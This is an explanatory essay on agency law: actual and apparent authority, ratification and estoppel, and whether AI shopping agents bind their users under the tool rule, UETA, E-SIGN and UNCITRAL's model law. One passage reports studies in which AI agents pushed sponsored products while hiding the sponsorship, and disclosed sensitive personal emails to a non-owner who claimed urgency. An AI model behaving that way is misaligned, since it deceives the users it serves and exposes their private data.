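# Actual Authority in Agency Law and When AI Agents Bind Their Users

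## How actual authority works, and how it differs from apparent authority

Agency law decides when one person's acts bind another. Shops, companies and governments rely on it daily, because they do most of their buying, selling and promising through other people, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. The person who acts is the agent, and the person they act for is the principal. The central concept is actual authority, the power an agent has when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has told or shown them, that the principal wants the act done.

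The subject has drawn new interest because of AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing orders, with little or no human review of each step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a February 2025 *Washington Post* column about an OpenAI agent that, while running errands for the columnist, made an unwanted purchase of a dozen eggs for $31. If the user refuses to pay and the seller sues, a court has to decide whose purchase it was. It is doubtful that software can be an agent in the legal sense, since the law requires a legal agent to be a person. But when the buyer was a human assistant, courts have an old and fairly settled method for deciding. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a free teaching text, lists four grounds, any one of which is enough for the seller to hold the assistant's employer to the contract: actual authority,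 apparent authority, ratification and estoppel.

### The relationship, and where its definition comes from

American courts usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under § 1.01, agency requires assent from both sides. The principal shows, by words or conduct, that another person is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. DeMott and Tan (2025), in an introduction to the American and English law, add that the purpose of agency is to give the legal agent power to change the principal's legal relations with other people. A volunteer can be a legal agent, because agency does not require pay. A stranger who sees a help-wanted advertisement,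 walks into the shop and starts serving customers is not a legal agent, because the owner never agreed to that person.

A Restatement is a private body's orderly statement of judge-made law, with comments and worked illustrations. No legislature enacts it. Brooklyn Law School's library guide classes Restatements as commentary that many courts find highly persuasive. Their drafters write as a common-law court would and may depart from the majority rule; The ALI Adviser describes their task as proposing the better rule and giving reasons for it. Judges had cited Restatements more than 210,000 times by July 2019, according to the American Law Institute's *When Legislatures and Agencies Rely on Restatements of the Law*. Balganesh (2022) warns in *Relying on Restatements* that because the text looks like a statute, courts slide into reading it as one and so narrow their own power to develop the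 common law. A Restatement section is therefore a good prediction of what an American court will hold, though a state's own precedents can lead to a different result.

### The test for actual authority

Under Section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wishes it, and that belief accords with "the principal's manifestations to the agent".

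A manifestation is anything by which a person shows assent or intention to someone else. Under § 3.01, actual authority requires a manifestation from the principal to the legal agent. Open Casebook gives the example of a bicycle shop assistant who reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, and who then buys the boss a $5 cup on the shop's account. Even if the assistant is right about the boss, there is probably no actual authority, because the belief came from the magazine. A principal can also make a manifestation through conduct. If the owner had known of earlier coffee runs and not objected, that acquiescence would be relevant under comment e to § 2.02.

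The legal agent must also actually hold the belief. An earlier version of the teaching text, Open Casebook's *Agency*, takes an example from the Restatement's illustrations. A photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what the photographer has said, the manager believes that this is all she may do. She deposits a magazine's cheque with a line printed on the back under which endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. She had no actual authority to release the claims because she did not believe she could, so a court need not ask what another manager might reasonably have believed.

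If a legal agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs under § 2.02(2), even if it would look odd to an outsider. If the agent does not know, the instruction is interpreted as a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret it, given its context and the agent's fiduciary duty. That duty prevents the agent from choosing an interpretation because it suits the agent. For example, an assistant who is given $5 and asked to get coffee could not reasonably interpret the request as permission to charge a $12,000 espresso machine to the shop, because no loyal assistant would read it that way.

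The law assesses actual authority at the moment the agent acts. Even detailed instructions leave the legal agent to decide what to do when the time comes (§ 2.02, comment c), so events between the instruction and the act matter. An order given on Monday may no longer authorize a purchase on Friday if the agent has since learned that the shop is closing. A principal who grants broad discretion and later regrets the result is still bound, as long as the agent used that discretion reasonably.

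### Express and implied authority

Actual authority consists of express authority, which the principal has stated, and implied authority, which a reasonable agent would infer from the instructions and circumstances. Section 2.02(1) extends actual authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", without which delegation would hardly be worthwhile. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of a driver who must take a package across the country and may buy petrol on the principal's account, but may not sell property to pay for the trip. A federal court in Texas went further in *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), which Desai and Riedl cite. It found that authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

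In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager hands an assistant a document at three in the afternoon, says that it is urgent and must reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the telephone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The manager did not expressly authorise FedEx, but Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had implied authority to use it, because the document was urgent, the manager gave no directions about how to send it, and FedEx is an ordinary choice. If the assistant paid out of pocket, the manager must reimburse the full $150. The assistant's choice need not be the cheapest or the one the manager would have made. But implied authority depends on what the assistant knew, so the case for it would look weaker if the manager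 had complained about courier bills the week before.

The second example, which Open Casebook adapts from the Restatement's illustrations, concerns terms attached to a deal. Paul engages Adam to buy first-edition gaming books on his behalf. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, because buying the books by contract requires one. But the seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school, and has slipped in a clause that sends all of Paul's tort claims for the bullying he suffered there to arbitration. Adam has no actual authority to accept that clause, because a reasonable person would not take an instruction to buy books as permission to give up a trial over something unrelated. A clause sending disputes about the books themselves to arbitration would be a harder case, because such terms are common in purchases.

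Two nursing-home cases show how small factual differences can change the scope of actual authority. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), a son had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for ten years, and she understood that he would handle the paperwork for her admission. The paperwork included an arbitration agreement. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that his actual authority covered only the documents the home required, because the arbitration agreement was optional and would have given up his mother's access to the courts. A federal court in Pennsylvania reached the opposite result in *Northern Health Facilities v. Batz* (2014). The patient, who was blind, told the nurse that his wife should sign for him and stayed in the room while she did. This gave her express authority to sign all the documents, including the arbitration agreement. The home in *Batz* could rely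 on a specific instruction about those documents, whereas the home in *Koricic* had to infer the son's authority from the general task of handling the admission paperwork.

### How actual authority ends

Actual authority can end by agreement, by the death of either party, by the principal's loss of legal capacity, or by a change of circumstances from which the legal agent should conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Under § 3.10(1), the principal may also revoke it, and the legal agent may renounce it, whatever their contract says. The main exception is a power given as security, such as one a lender holds to protect a loan.

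Revocation takes effect only when the legal agent has notice of it, because actual authority rests on what the agent reasonably believes, and a principal's private change of mind does not make that belief unreasonable. If an employer decides at noon to cancel a purchase but does not tell the assistant until two, the employer must pay for what the assistant bought at one. Likewise, when an individual principal dies, the agent's authority continues until the agent has notice of the death.

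However, notice to the agent does not inform the seller. Section 3.11 therefore provides that the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts as long as the third party can reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. If a company dismisses a buyer, that buyer may still be able to bind it later that day to a contract with a supplier who has dealt with the buyer for years.

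### Apparent authority

Under §§ 2.03 and 3.03, a person has apparent authority to bind a principal if the third party reasonably believes that the person has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. In ordinary business the two kinds of authority exist together, so nobody needs to tell them apart. But a legal agent can have apparent authority without actual authority when the agent knows of a limit that the third party does not.

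| | Actual authority | Apparent authority |
|---|---|---|
| Whose belief counts | The legal agent's | The third party's |
| To whom the principal made the manifestation | The legal agent | The third party, directly or through others |
| What the principal can recover from the legal agent | Nothing for the act itself; the principal must cover the agent's authorised expenses | Where actual authority was missing, the loss that the act caused |

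The last row follows from § 8.09, which gives legal agents a duty to act only within their actual authority and to obey lawful instructions. An agent who acts with only apparent authority therefore binds the principal but breaches that duty.

The source of the third party's belief matters most in litigation. In August 2003 Albert Arillotta wrote to CSX Transportation, offering to buy old railcars for scrap. He said he was "from interstate demolition and recovery express" and used an email address at recoveryexpress.com. Arillotta was a partner in Interstate Demolition, which borrowed office space and email from Recovery Express because two of Recovery's officers had an interest in Interstate. CSX handed over the railcars and sent invoices for $115,757.36. Arillotta's cheque bounced, Interstate ceased to exist, and CSX sued Recovery.

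In *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Recovery Express, Inc.* (2006), Judge Young found no actual authority because CSX had no evidence that Recovery had ever led Arillotta to think he could buy railcars for it. On apparent authority, he separated the facts that came from Recovery from those that came from Arillotta. CSX had learned of the shared street address, telephone and fax numbers, if at all, through Arillotta, so they were not evidence of Recovery's conduct. The only thing CSX knew Recovery itself had done was give Arillotta an email address. Young held that relying on that alone was unreasonable as a matter of law, because otherwise any employee with company email, "down to the night watchman", could commit the company as its president can. He compared the address to business cards, company cars and letterhead, and noted that CSX could have asked for a purchase order. DeMott's *Agency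 Law in Cyberspace* explains that such items are not enough because they show some association with a company but, unlike a job title, do not indicate what the holder may do for it. DeMott's reading carries some weight because she was the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter.

*Kidd v. Edison* reached the opposite result because the principal had given its agent a recognisable job. Thomas A. Edison, Inc. promoted its phonographs with "tone test" recitals, at which a singer performed a song and the machine then reproduced it. The company sent a man named Fuller to engage the singers, with instructions to promise pay only for recitals that dealers booked. The singer Kidd said he had engaged her at $300 a week from October to April, whether or not the company booked her. The jury believed her and awarded $6,885.45. On appeal, in *Thomas A. Edison, Inc. v. Kidd*, Judge Coxe (1917) upheld the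 verdict and thought it most unlikely that a popular singer would commit to one company for nearly six months with no promise of pay.

Learned Hand, the trial judge, wrote the better-known opinion. Hand (1917), in *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, measured Fuller's position by the custom of the trade. Tone tests were new, but hiring singers for recitals was not, and a condition like Edison's was unheard of in that business, so a singer dealing with Fuller had no reason to suspect it. Hand declined to rest the result on Edison having misled her, since the company had never communicated with her. He reasoned instead that people appoint agents so that third parties need not keep going back to the principal, and that this purpose fails if every private instruction can undo a deal. He accepted that it might be unfair to bind a principal to a "total departure" from the business entrusted to the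 agent, but held that minor deviations in carrying it out come with the choice to delegate.

DeMott notes that apparent authority is also useful when the legal agent did have actual authority but the proof lies in conversations the seller never heard. If the deal turns out badly, the principal may deny having given permission, and the agent may go along with the denial. The seller can then rely on what the principal showed to outsiders.

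### Ratification and estoppel

A principal who isn't bound by either kind of authority can still accept the deal. This is called ratification, and it gives the unauthorised act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. In *Ratification*, DeMott describes the requirements as a compromise between consent and fairness. For consent, the principal must know all the material facts and accept the particular act. In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado case she discusses, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and disappeared with the money. The client then recovered the same sum from the state bar's client protection fund. The insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this payment. The court refused to reach that conclusion without more facts, because nothing the client signed had told him that the payment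 would have that effect.

Ratification can be unfair to the seller because it works like an option. A principal who learns of an unauthorised purchase can watch the market, then keep the bargain if prices rise or disown it if they fall, while the seller has passed up other buyers. Courts can limit this by inferring consent from conduct. Keeping the benefit of the deal after learning how it came about is strong evidence of ratification, and silence can be enough where past dealings would lead the seller to expect an objection. A principal can also ratify an act only if the person who did it was the principal's agent or claimed to be. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case in which five companies were accused of ratifying another firm's unlawful text-message advertisement. The court, treating the Restatement as the federal common law of agency,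 held that they could not ratify the act of a sender that had not acted as their agent.

Estoppel covers people who made no manifestation. Under § 2.05, a person is liable to a third party who justifiably changed position to their own detriment in the belief that a transaction was on that person's account. The person must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and taken no reasonable steps to correct it. Apparent authority requires no detrimental change of position, so it can bind the principal before the third party has shipped or spent anything. Under § 2.06, a principal whose existence the third party did not suspect cannot rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have assumed had the principal been known.

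### What the legal agent owes

If none of these grounds applies, the seller has no contract with the principal and must look to the person who placed the order for compensation. Anyone who purports to contract for someone else impliedly promises that they have the power to do so. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* takes this rule from § 6.10 of the Restatement and explains that agents can avoid liability by telling the seller in advance that they make no such promise. The liability also ends if the principal later ratifies the contract. A seller in CSX's position would therefore have a claim against Arillotta, but could recover only as much as Arillotta is able to pay.

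Even authorised agents can be liable on a contract if they do not disclose the principal. A seller who does not know that a principal exists, or who it is, cannot judge whether that principal can pay, and so may hold the agent to the deal. A legal agent who exceeds actual authority may have to compensate the principal for the loss and may not be reimbursed. Desai and Riedl add that a disloyal agent can forfeit accrued pay and face punitive damages.

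## Can software hold authority?

Under current American law, software cannot hold actual authority, because only a person can be a legal agent. A court that wants to hold a user to an AI agent's purchase must therefore rely on another rule, usually the tool rule, which treats software as the user's instrument and its acts as the user's own. Some scholars expect this rule to become unrealistic as software makes more decisions, and they would make the software itself a legal agent or even a legal person. Others look to the company that supplies it.

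### The personhood requirement and the tool rule

Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* sets out the Third Restatement's definition of a person, which covers individuals, governments, and any organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Corporations qualify, but animals do not. Comment e to § 1.04 classes computer programs with animals as instrumentalities, meaning things that people use to change their own legal position.

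DeMott explained the rule in 2006, the year the Restatement appeared. Even a ship, which a claimant can sue in some cases, is not a person for this purpose, because it does not instruct a lawyer or appoint agents. DeMott compares a program that makes transactions within set limits to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The comparison matters most when something goes wrong. An employer is not vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits on a "frolic", a venture of the employee's own outside the job, but software has no job to leave, so this exception does not apply to it. If software malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user as it would if a fax machine had garbled the order.

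Twenty years later, DeMott reached the same conclusion about AI agents in "When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency" (May 2026). Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott describes such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik points out that a legal agent needs its own assets because it is liable for losses it causes. How independently the software works makes no difference. Mik adds that legislatures grant legal capacity, so technical progress cannot create it. DeMott leaves some room for apparent authority where a person holds software out to others, though Mik doubts that it would often apply.

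Powell thinks the Restatement's treatment of software is out of date. Comment e says only that programs are instrumentalities "at present", and an article cited in its notes was about machines that simply follow their programming. Powell distinguishes these from autonomous systems, which can work in undefined environments and react to events that nobody anticipated, and argues that the law should recognise such systems as persons. "At present" suggests that the drafters expected to revisit the question. But their test is whether something can hold rights and owe duties, and greater autonomy does not give a system that capacity. The Restatement classes a guard dog as an instrumentality even though the dog can also react to events that nobody anticipated.

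### Chopra and White's five solutions

Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case for going beyond the tool rule. Their 2004 paper *Artificial Agents* began with three difficulties about contracts made by software. First, a contract needs two parties, and software cannot be one because it is not a person, so the parties must be the buyer and the seller. Second, the parties must agree on the terms, but a buyer whose software chose the terms may not know them. Third, the parties must intend to be legally bound, which is hard to say of a buyer who does not know that the contract exists. Chopra and White compared five solutions to these difficulties. The solutions also differ in who bears the loss when software behaves erratically.

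The tool rule removes all three difficulties by treating whatever the software does as the user's own act, intended or not. Chopra and White accepted that this looked like common sense at the time, but noted that it is stricter on users than the law is on principals of human agents, who can disown some unauthorised acts. Chopra later explained in *Communications of the ACM* that the rule is harder to justify when nobody has fixed the terms in advance and no human reviews the final deal. The software may then reach a reasoned decision that its user would have rejected. Calling the software a means of communication is misleading in that case, because the user had made no decision for it to communicate.

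Two more solutions come from ordinary contract law. Under the unilateral offer doctrine, a person can make an offer to the whole world, which anyone accepts by doing what it asks, as with a prize competition. A shop that runs a sales website could be making such an offer to honour whatever contracts the site concludes. Under the objective theory of intention, which dominates in the United States, a person's intention is what the other side could reasonably take it to be, even if the person privately intended something else. The Canadian scholar Ian Kerr objected that both theories fail once software sets terms by itself, because users cannot assent to contracts they neither know of nor can predict.

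Chopra and White replied that Kerr had conflated autonomy with unpredictability. A good employee makes many decisions that the employer doesn't know about at the time, but stays within predictable limits, and software can do the same. On their account, the two theories fail only when the software acts so erratically that no reasonable third party would think the user had agreed. That is a good answer for routine purchases. But Chopra and White doubted that either theory should decide to whom the software's acts are attributed, because agency law decides this for human agents.

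Their fourth solution is therefore to treat the software as the user's legal agent without making it a person. It would have authority to make any contract that it is instructed or permitted to make and has the means to make. The fifth solution is to make the software a legal person as well. A third party could then sue it for claiming authority it did not have, as a seller can sue a human agent. Chopra and White thought this a small gain, because people seldom sue on that ground. It was also unclear what assets the software would pay from, or whether many copies of one program working together would be one person or several.

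### Could software be a legal agent without being a person?

By the time of their 2011 book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White had settled on the fourth solution for contracts. Chopra's article in Communications of the ACM argues that it would let courts draw on a large body of existing law about attribution, knowledge and liability. Users would not be liable for acts outside the software's authority, and third parties would know when they had a contract. Chopra wrote that the purpose is more to protect the people who employ programs and deal with them than to give programs rights. The solution works only if four objections can be answered, and the 2004 paper already contained attempted answers to them.

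In reply to critics who argued that software cannot consent to anything because it is not a person, Chopra and White cited Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. The example shows that a legal system can allow a non-person to bind someone else, but not that American law does, because the Restatement denies programs the capacity that Roman law recognised in slaves. Slaves were also human beings who could understand an instruction and in fact agree to carry it out, so the example leaves open whether software can do either.

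The next objection was that software lacks the intellect to exchange promises. Chopra and White replied with the objective theory. A shopping site that emails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records does what a telephone clerk would do, and they thought courts had no better evidence of intention than behaviour. Their reply is convincing for the sale itself, because a third party can go only by outward signs, but less so for the relationship between the software and its user, because a program that starts a task does not take on a legal agent's duties or any liability for breaking them.

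Actual authority also depends on the legal agent's own belief. Chopra and White replace that belief with instructions, permissions and means. A court might find these easier to establish, since it could read the user's instructions and the software's settings. But this would be a new test for authority, and existing case law on reasonable belief would not apply directly.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), which concerns bots that collect online content, gives bots' inability to consent as a reason to keep the tool rule. It adds that whether a bot is a tool or a legal agent hardly matters, because its activity would bind its deployer either way. But a legal agent's unauthorised acts do not always bind the principal, so the two approaches can lead to different results.

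Some legal systems require a contract between principal and legal agent, and software cannot make one in its own name. Chopra and White accepted that these systems would have to consider personhood for software or move to the Anglo-American model, which they correctly said does not require a contract. But § 1.01 also requires the legal agent to agree, which they left out when they said only the principal's willingness to be bound was necessary.

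The last objection concerned soundness of mind. A child can act for an adult, but a legal agent must understand the nature of the act. Chopra and White largely conceded this objection, accepting that the law would have to adapt the rule before it could treat software without human-like intelligence as a legal agent. If courts judged understanding by behaviour, as they proposed for intention, an AI agent might satisfy the rule by correctly explaining what an order committed its user to.

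These replies make a reasonable case for changing the law, but they do not show that existing doctrine already covers software. DeMott, responding to the book at an online symposium in 2012, disputed how exactly agency doctrine fits, although according to Chopra's *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* (2012), she did not think the attempt completely off-base. Anthony Bellia, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), was harsher, and wrote that the resulting relationship "would be unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) offers a narrower version that avoids part of this criticism. It would treat an algorithm that plays the role of a human agent in making a contract as a "constructive agent" for that purpose only, and the company using it as having authorised or ratified the deal.

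In 2004, Chopra and White expected the tool rule to survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice", with legal agency and perhaps personhood following as software became more sophisticated. Later they wanted legal agency straight away. *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Blackman 2012), a blog post about the book, quotes an abstract that calls "a limited form of legal agency" the most satisfying answer on legal and economic grounds.

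Their view of personhood changed less. The 2004 paper said personhood was neither necessary nor desirable to explain software's contracts, though it might come eventually. The book claimed that software could in principle meet the conditions for legal personality. The publisher's description presents the book as an argument for personhood, but Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, complained that readers were concentrating on its most speculative chapter. Chopra thought the law might already apply that status to contracts, but preferred to begin with legal agency because it would achieve the same outcomes with a smaller change.

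### The provider as the user's legal agent

If a legal agent must be a person, the software's provider is an obvious candidate. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood imagine a company whose AI shopping assistant compares prices and buys goods for customers. The assistant cannot make agreements for itself or be liable on them. But if the company operates the assistant, a customer might persuade a court that the company is the customer's legal agent. The software would then be the company's tool. They expect a court to consider how the customer set up the assistant and what the terms of service say, among other factors.

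The provider would then owe the customer a fiduciary's duties, including loyalty. Some providers' terms already declare an agency relationship, according to Stern and Greenwood, while others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because legal agents are held to a high standard. That label would not settle whether a provider is a legal agent, since outside lawyers and brokers are often both independent contractors and legal agents.

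This approach satisfies the personhood requirement, and a company can agree to duties and pay damages. It is less clear that the user has enough control. DeMott discusses *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a defamation case about an email posted on a website. The email said that the plaintiff owned paintings looted in the Second World War. The site's sponsor had given the operator $8,000 but had no right to control what the operator published. All the judges agreed that the operator was not the sponsor's agent, so the sponsor was not liable for the operator's conduct. A user who tells a shopping assistant what to buy has more control than that sponsor, but cannot see or change much of what determines how the assistant shops.

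Cheong, Hua and colleagues develop this into a general objection in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. Agency law assumes that one principal directs one legal agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the user and on the companies that trained the model, host it, built a product around it and supply the agent's tools. Cheong and colleagues argue that none of these companies alone fits the role of legal agent, and that the user has no contract with most of them.

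Shared control can also make an AI agent disloyal. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can influence an agent too. In a study by Shapira and colleagues (2026), AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than their owner presented the request as urgent.

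These results are good evidence that AI agents do not reliably serve their users, but they do not prove that a provider cannot be a legal agent. A broker who takes secret commissions is still the client's agent, and the client can sue for the disloyalty. The law also treats each link in a chain of agents as a separate pair, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. A user who deals with a single company could therefore hold it to a legal agent's duties and leave it to seek compensation from its suppliers. The objection is stronger when no single company runs the service, for example when a user downloads a model and connects it to tools from several sources. Lee (2025) agrees in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that hidden principals undermine the aims of agency law, but would adapt its legal tools to deal with them.

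The test for actual authority is still hard to apply to the provider, because it depends on what the legal agent believed when it acted, and no one at the provider knows about an individual customer's order for eggs. A court would have to rely on what the provider understood when it designed the service and accepted the customer, or treat the software's record of the instructions as the provider's own understanding.

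Duties also do little good if nobody can enforce them. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl are more hopeful that engineering can help. They point to client-server systems, in which a program must send its requests to another computer that can refuse them. They argue that such designs address several of the concerns behind agency law, arguably more strongly than the law does by disciplining a human agent.

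### Proposals for personhood

Several proposals in 2026 returned to the fifth solution. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and its owners would have to be publicly identified. A managing AI would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited tokens to other AI systems, such as one that permits purchases of up to $100. A seller's computer would check the token before accepting the order.

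Any act that an AI system performed under the A-corp's credentials would be the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not argue that a subordinate system had exceeded its powers. An act performed without valid credentials would not legally be the A-corp's. This would replace the inquiry into belief with a check that a machine can make instantly. But the check shows only that a purchase was within the permitted limits. For example, a $100 limit would not prevent the purchase of a dozen overpriced eggs. The contract would also bind the A-corp rather than its owners, who would normally risk only their stake. To bind the human owner directly, the A-corp would have to act as that person's legal agent, and the ordinary rules of authority would apply again.

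Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the corporation and the Hindu idol, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. Legal personality alone would give people a name to sue, but no representative, assets or means of stopping the agent. The A-corp partly answers this criticism because it has registered owners and its own property, but AI systems would still do the work of the human officeholders. Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and cars, and require registration, proof of financial responsibility and a way to suspend an AI agent's activity.

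Politicians are divided too. President Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations, as Pearson notes in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*. Idaho has a law against AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* reports that its sponsor, Senator Nichols, said giving machines the same standing as humans or corporations could cause confusion in courts and contracts.

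### What the user would be deemed to know

The law charges a principal with notice of facts that a legal agent knows, when those facts are material to the agent's duties. If AI agents became legal agents, this rule would apply to their users, who would also be bound by the agents' contracts. Suppose an AI agent reads a report of flood damage to a used car, then buys the car without telling the user about the report. The law would treat the user like someone whose human assistant had read it, and the user could have trouble claiming later not to have known about the damage.

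The law could attribute knowledge that a program acquires to the company using it. An article in *Communications of the ACM* gives customer information acquired during a transaction as one example. Chopra counted this as an advantage, and later argued in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* that treating programs as legal agents would protect privacy better. A company could no longer say that it knew nothing about its customers' messages because only a program had read them.

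According to Mik, DeMott's 2026 paper suggests that imputing an AI system's knowledge to its user or developer could "simplify litigation", because a third party would not have to prove what the user or developer personally knew. The paper also warns that imputation might charge them with knowing everything material that the system had processed or inferred. Mik is wary even of the benefit, because the doctrine developed for knowledge in human brains and it is difficult to extract what a neural network has learned from its weights, the numerical settings that training produces.

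Much depends on where the information is stored. If the AI agent read the flood report during the purchase, its activity log may record this, and a court could treat the log much like notes in a human assistant's file. If the only trace of the report is in the model's weights, left there by training, imputation would treat the user as knowing a fact that neither the user nor the provider could readily look up.

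## How statutes and courts attribute software's acts to its user

In most American contracts, the tool rule now operates through statutes passed long before AI agents existed. The main one is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Congress followed in 2000 with the E-SIGN Act, now the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. A state that adopts the official version of UETA may apply it in place of E-SIGN's general rules.

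Both statutes prevent people from escaping a contract merely because it is electronic. UETA's drafters stressed that it is not a general contracting statute and leaves the substantive rules of contract law unchanged. A seller who sues over an AI agent's order therefore needs both the statute and ordinary substantive law.

### Whose act it is

Under section 2(6) of UETA, an "electronic agent" includes a program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review or action by an individual. The drafters meant a tool rather than a legal agent. In their official comment, they hold the person who employs the tool responsible for the results because a tool "has no independent volition of its own".

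An AI agent that places orders by itself fits this definition easily. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but thought it conceivable that artificial intelligence would produce some that act "autonomously, and not just automatically". In that case, they wrote, courts could construe the definition accordingly. A judge could cite this comment either to keep learning systems within the definition or to hold that the reasoning about tools no longer suits them. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition depends on the absence of human review and doesn't mention how the program reaches its decisions.

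Section 9(a) contains the attribution rule. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", which the other side may prove in any manner. According to the drafters, a person's acts include those of human agents and electronic agents. They give three examples of a purchase order that belongs to the buyer:

- The buyer types their own name on an emailed order.
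- An employee, acting with authority, types the buyer's name.
- The buyer's computer, programmed to order goods when it receives inventory data within particular parameters, issues an order in the buyer's name.

The employee in the second example has authority, and the computer in the third is doing what its owner programmed it to do. Neither example covers an actor that goes beyond its limits. The drafters did not intend section 9 to change existing rules of attribution, and their preface leaves "law outside this Act" to determine whether a record is attributable to a person. Yet it also states that machines' actions "will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. These two statements are consistent only if the outside law already treats software as the user's tool. A court that accepted Chopra and White's case for legal agency could apply the rules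 of authority through section 9 without contradicting its wording.

The seller must also connect the order to a particular user. Passwords, PINs and encryption keys can help, and the drafters expected them to matter most when a buyer blames a hacker. Once the record is attributed to the user, its effect under section 9(b) depends on the circumstances in which it was made, including any agreement between the parties.

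E-SIGN is even less specific about attribution. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7001(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Section 7001 contains no test for attribution, so the seller must prove it under some other law. Section 7001(b) preserves other rules about people's rights and obligations, except requirements that contracts be written, signed or on paper. A New York court applying E-SIGN would therefore have to look to the state's own law to decide whether an AI agent's order was the user's act.

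The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on international trade law adopted in July 2024, offers a more direct rule (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it. Under article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, such as the rules of a trading platform they have both joined, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the system's action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently to the same input.

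UNCITRAL's accompanying guide explains how to identify that person when a third party runs the system. Relevant factors include who deployed it, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the action. A shopping assistant's provider controls many of these parameters, but the customer sets the assistant to work and receives the goods, so the customer is likely to be the person who uses it to buy. The customer need not know about each step the software takes, and the customer keeps any claim against the provider.

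Article 7 leaves agency law in place. Suppose a company's purchasing manager uses an AI agent to order stock. A court might attribute the order to the manager, and would then ask whether the manager, rather than the AI agent, had actual or apparent authority to place it for the company.

### Contracts that no individual reviewed

Even when an electronic agent's acts are attributed to its user, the user may object that they never intended to make the contract. Section 14 of UETA answers this objection by allowing two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts this rule in the same words. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A user who switches on an AI agent and gives it access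 to a shopping account therefore cannot avoid a contract just by proving that they were asleep when it bought something.

Section 14 also covers a person who deals with someone else's software, as most online shoppers do. That person can make a contract by taking an action they are free to refuse, if they know or have reason to know that the action will cause the software to complete the deal.

However, the section provides only that a contract "may be formed" in these ways, and leaves the terms to the ordinary law. The seller must still show an offer and an acceptance, and the buyer can still plead fraud or mistake. If an AI agent clicks through a page containing an arbitration clause, section 14 defeats the argument that no contract is possible without a human reader, but it does not settle whether the clause became part of the contract.

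Many AI agents fill a basket and wait for the user to press the final button. The seller then has a simpler argument, because the user personally adopted the order. UETA's drafters treat a click on "I agree" as a signature when the person clicks intending to be bound. The purchase would usually still count as an automated transaction, since the definition requires only that one side's actions go without human review, and the shop's computer normally handles its side alone.

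### Errors in an automated order

Section 10(2) of UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes. If a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to check or correct the number, the shopper can avoid the order. To do so, the shopper must tell the seller promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them.

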